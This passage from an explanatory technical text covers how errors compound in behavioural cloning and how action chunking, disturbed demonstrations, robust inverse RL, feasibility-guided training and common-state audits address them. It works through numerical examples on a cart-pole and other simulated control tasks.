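A learner that copies this rule cancels the pull of y on x. Suppose it also responds to a deviation in x by adding ax to the control. Each deviation is then (1.2 + a) times the last in the first system and (a − 0.95) times the last in the second. Deviations shrink in the first system only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in the second only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes the deviation grow by a factor of 1.075 per step in either system, or about 1,400 over 100 steps. Applying no control would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert.

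The milder bound for behavioural cloning, in which the loss grows only with 1/(1 − γ)², is consistent with this result. That bound depends on how often the learner's action differs from the expert's by any amount. With continuous actions, the learner's action can be within 0.001 of the expert's in every state without ever matching it exactly. The measured error is then 100 per cent, and the bound is uninformative.

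Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a system from their proof. During behavioural cloning, the action error on held-out expert data fell while the largest deviation in the policy's own runs rose. Over long runs, random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system is stable when left alone. They built the system to be difficult, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is in practice.

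Action error on the expert's data cannot reveal the problem, because the expert never deviates in x. Running the learned policy and comparing its occupancy with the expert's can reveal it if the runs are long enough. For example, if grid cells are one unit wide and the expert's path runs through the middle of one cell, the deviation that starts at 0.001 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each step takes the learner out of that cell at step 35. The total variation between the two occupancies is therefore zero in a 30-step test and 0.32 in a 50-step test.

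### Action chunks and disturbed demonstrations

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that two practices roboticists already used can prevent exponential growth, each under different conditions.

In action chunking, the policy observes the state, predicts several actions and carries them out before observing the state again. If the system is stable when left alone, a deviation shrinks during each chunk because the policy does not react to it. Suppose each new decision can double a deviation and the system then shrinks it by a tenth per step. Over a chunk of seven steps, the deviation changes by a factor of at most 2 × 0.9⁷, or 0.96, so it no longer grows. With chunks of six steps, the factor could be 1.06, so the deviation could still grow.

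Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the chunks are long enough, the squared deviation over a whole run is at most a constant times the squared action error on the expert's data, and this constant does not depend on the length of the run. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability. The proof treats each chunk as the result of simulating a policy in a model of the system. The model may be wrong, but the policy must be stable in it.

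Executing actions in chunks can help in one environment and do harm in another. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to hang up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action helped much less. The arm's low-level controller tracked the commanded positions, which made the system stable between decisions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

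Unstable systems require different demonstrations. In the second practice, random disturbances are added to the expert's actions before they reach the system, but the data record the actions the expert intended, so they include the expert's recoveries from small deviations. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing disturbed runs with ordinary ones, because disturbances can shift the average path and leave too little data on the usual one. If the expert keeps the system stable, and the dynamics and policies are smooth, their bound on the squared deviation grows linearly with the length of the run instead of exponentially.

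Disturbances spread the expert's visits most in the directions where action errors have the largest effect. This spread is more local than the broad coverage that maximises state entropy. In a related result, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behavioural cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert keeps the system stable and its visits at each step are spread smoothly enough around its path.

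On HalfCheetah, disturbed demonstrations worked about as well as methods that repeatedly collect more data from the expert. When the disturbances were large, recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones worked very badly. The best demonstrations for training can therefore visit a wider range of states than the finished policy should. Collecting them is also risky, since a random push near a hazard may cause a failure.

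### Changed dynamics

Demonstrations that include disturbances teach recovery under the dynamics of the expert's environment. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) is an early theoretical study of what happens when those dynamics change. The learner receives an expert's state occupancy in one environment and has to match it in another, as when a self-driving car learns from demonstrations in a different model of car.

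Methods that match only states across two environments assume that the reward depends only on the state, because reaching the same state may take different actions in each environment. For example, a heavier pole may need harder pushes. Matching both states and actions gives the strongest guarantee in a fixed environment, but it can be the wrong aim when the dynamics change.

Their bound uses the largest difference between the two environments' next-state probabilities. For each state and action, add up the absolute differences over all possible next states, and let D be the largest such sum. Compare this learner with one whose expert demonstrated in the learner's own environment. If the reward in any state lies between −R and R, the two learners' returns differ by at most

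γRD / (1 − γ)².

If 1 per cent of the probability moves from one next state to another, D is 0.02. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1.8, while the largest possible difference in returns is 20. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 198 and the largest possible difference is 200, so the bound rules out almost nothing. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so no smaller bound holds in general.

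Sometimes no policy can match the expert's occupancy in the new environment. Suppose that on a slippery track the two-state cart moves from the centre to the edge with a probability of at least 0.2 under any policy, and returns with a probability of at most 0.5. In the long run it then spends at least 0.2/0.7, or 28.6 per cent, of its time at the edge, so it cannot match an expert that spent 16.7 per cent there. Viano and colleagues give a test for whether a match exists, based on the flow equation. As stated, the test checks only that the equations have a solution, which could include negative action probabilities.

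Their robust method searches for a policy that aligns with the expert's occupancy under the worst dynamics within a chosen distance D of the learner's own. They train it without access to those other dynamics by adding an opponent that controls a fraction 1 − α of the actions. At α = 0.9, the intended set contains all dynamics with D up to 0.2. In tests with finite and continuous states, the method performed more consistently than the standard one when the dynamics were mismatched. Users still have to choose α, often without knowing how much the environments differ.

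A policy that is robust to one kind of disturbance can be less robust to another. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) compared cart-pole policies in *safe-control-gym*, a benchmark of simulated control tasks, under random noise in the force on the cart and under changes in the pole's length. A policy trained against adversaries that disturbed the force coped well with the noise but was less robust to changes in pole length. Training PPO with randomly varied pole lengths made it more robust to those changes. Two controllers that used a model of the cart also seemed less affected by pole length than the learned policies without a model, although Yuan and colleagues did not fully tune every method.

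A policy that resists noise may still fail when the pole changes. Suppose a small lean would grow by a factor of 1.1 per step without control, and the policy's push subtracts 1.8 times the lean. Each lean is then −0.7 times the previous one, so the lean shrinks, and disturbances of up to 1 unit per step cannot build up a lean of more than about 3.3 units. If a different pole makes each push 20 per cent more effective, the factor becomes 1.1 − 2.16, or −1.06. The pole then swings 6 per cent further at every step, even without noise.

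### Safety across unknown conditions

Another difficulty with training on many pole lengths is that some conditions may be impossible to survive. For example, if a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 15 m/s, and the car in front keeps its speed, the car behind has to brake at 5.6 m/s² or more to avoid a collision. If ice limits braking to 2 m/s², every policy fails.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects two common ways of training. Training for the best average result gives little weight to rare conditions. If snow makes up 1 per cent of the training runs, crashing every time it snows adds only 1 percentage point to a policy's average failure rate. Training for the worst case avoids this problem but fails if the set includes a condition in which no policy can avoid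 failure, because all policies then have the same worst result.

So and colleagues instead look for the largest set of conditions in which one policy can always stay safe. Each condition specifies the starting state, the dynamics and the hazard set. Their algorithm, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, estimates this set while training the policy. With deterministic dynamics, a safe run proves that a condition is survivable, but a crash may only mean that the current policy is poor. The algorithm therefore records every condition in which some policy has stayed safe and trains a classifier on a mixture of these successes and the current policy's results.

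Suppose the successes make up 80 per cent of the mixture and both sources sample a certain condition equally often. If an earlier policy survived that condition but the current one always crashes, an ideal classifier gives it an 80 per cent chance of being survivable, while an impossible condition gets zero. The algorithm then trains more often on conditions that no policy has yet survived and on those that the current policy no longer handles well.

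In this study, coverage means the conditions in which a policy stays safe, not the share of states it visits. For difficult starting conditions in simulated tasks, So and colleagues report over 50 per cent more coverage than the best existing method. This relative gain alone does not show how many conditions remained unsafe. The policy also receives the condition as an input. A real car would have to estimate the road's grip, and the guarantee for a correctly identified condition would not cover an error in that estimate.

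### Scoring policies on the same states

When two policies behave differently in a test, the cause may be the states they reach or the actions they take there. Scoring both policies on the same set of states separates these two causes, which the state-action occupancy combines.

*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several policies trained with PPO to make a simulated dog stand using 38 actuators. Some policies chose actions near the actuators' limits much more often than others. One policy had received a bonus for the entropy of its raw output, another had received one for the entropy of the action after a function squeezed it into the permitted range, and a third had received no entropy bonus. Two more had penalties on extreme actions. The paper uses "occupancy" to mean the share of actions near a limit, not visits to states.

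The common-state audit used five sets of states, each collected from ten episodes of one policy, and scored every policy on every set. The table gives the percentage of average actions whose distance from a limit is at most 5 per cent of the permitted range.

| Source of the states | Policy with raw-entropy bonus | Policy without bonus | Policy with squeezed-entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-entropy policy | 37.1 | 28.3 | 4.6 |
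| Policy without bonus | 38.0 | 22.3 | 5.2 |
| Squeezed-entropy policy | 42.1 | 28.6 | 1.9 |
| Equal mixture of all five policies | 39.7 | 27.0 | 4.5 |

These three policies ranked in the same order on every collection of states and in all three training seeds, so differences in the states they visited do not explain the ranking. The states did affect the percentages. The squeezed-entropy policy chose actions near a limit 1.9 per cent of the time on its own states but 4.6 to 5.4 per cent on the other policies' states. All five policies had their lowest average percentage on their own states, so testing a policy only in its own runs could underestimate how often it would choose actions near a limit elsewhere.

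The same method could expose a weakness that does not show up in ordinary test runs. Suppose policy A spends 20 per cent of its steps at the edge and pushes outwards in a tenth of them, while policy B spends 2 per cent of its steps there and always pushes outwards. Both then push outwards at the edge in 2 per cent of all steps. On a shared collection with 20 per cent of its states at the edge, the figure stays at 2 per cent for A but rises to 20 per cent for B. If gusts often blow the cart to the edge after deployment, B will perform much worse than A.

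An audit of this kind scores one action at a time and does not follow what happens next. Resetting a simulator to the shared states and letting each policy run from there would show whether the policy recovers. It would also test how the policies behave in states where the expert's runs do not constrain them.

### Test conditions that resemble deployment

An occupancy comparison is more informative about deployment if the tests vary the conditions that may change there. For the cart, these could be pole length, motor strength, track friction and gust force. Testing three values of each gives 81 combinations. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate in each combination is below about 1 per cent takes about 300 episodes per combination without a failure, or 24,300 in all. The team should also keep some combinations out of training, because the adversarially trained cart-pole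 policy was robust mainly to the type of disturbance it had trained against.

The team then has to report each combination separately. A policy that never enters the hazard set in 80 combinations but spends half its time there in the 81st has an average share of only 0.6 per cent. The runs should last as long as they would in deployment, since a 30-step test can miss a deviation that is obvious after 50 steps. Some runs should start away from the usual path, including in states that other policies visit.

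The expert should be tested under the same conditions as the learner whenever possible. On the slippery track, even the best policy spends 28.6 per cent of its time at the edge. Comparing a learner's edge visits on that track with the expert's 16.7 per cent on the normal track would wrongly attribute the extra 11.9 percentage points to the learner. If the expert also fails, the condition may be impossible to handle. It then cannot help rank the policies, but it may show where the cart should not operate.

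Engineers can keep checking after deployment whether the tests still apply. If the cart reaches combinations of position, speed and angle that never occurred in testing, they can compare its current dynamics with the tested range and start new test runs from those states.
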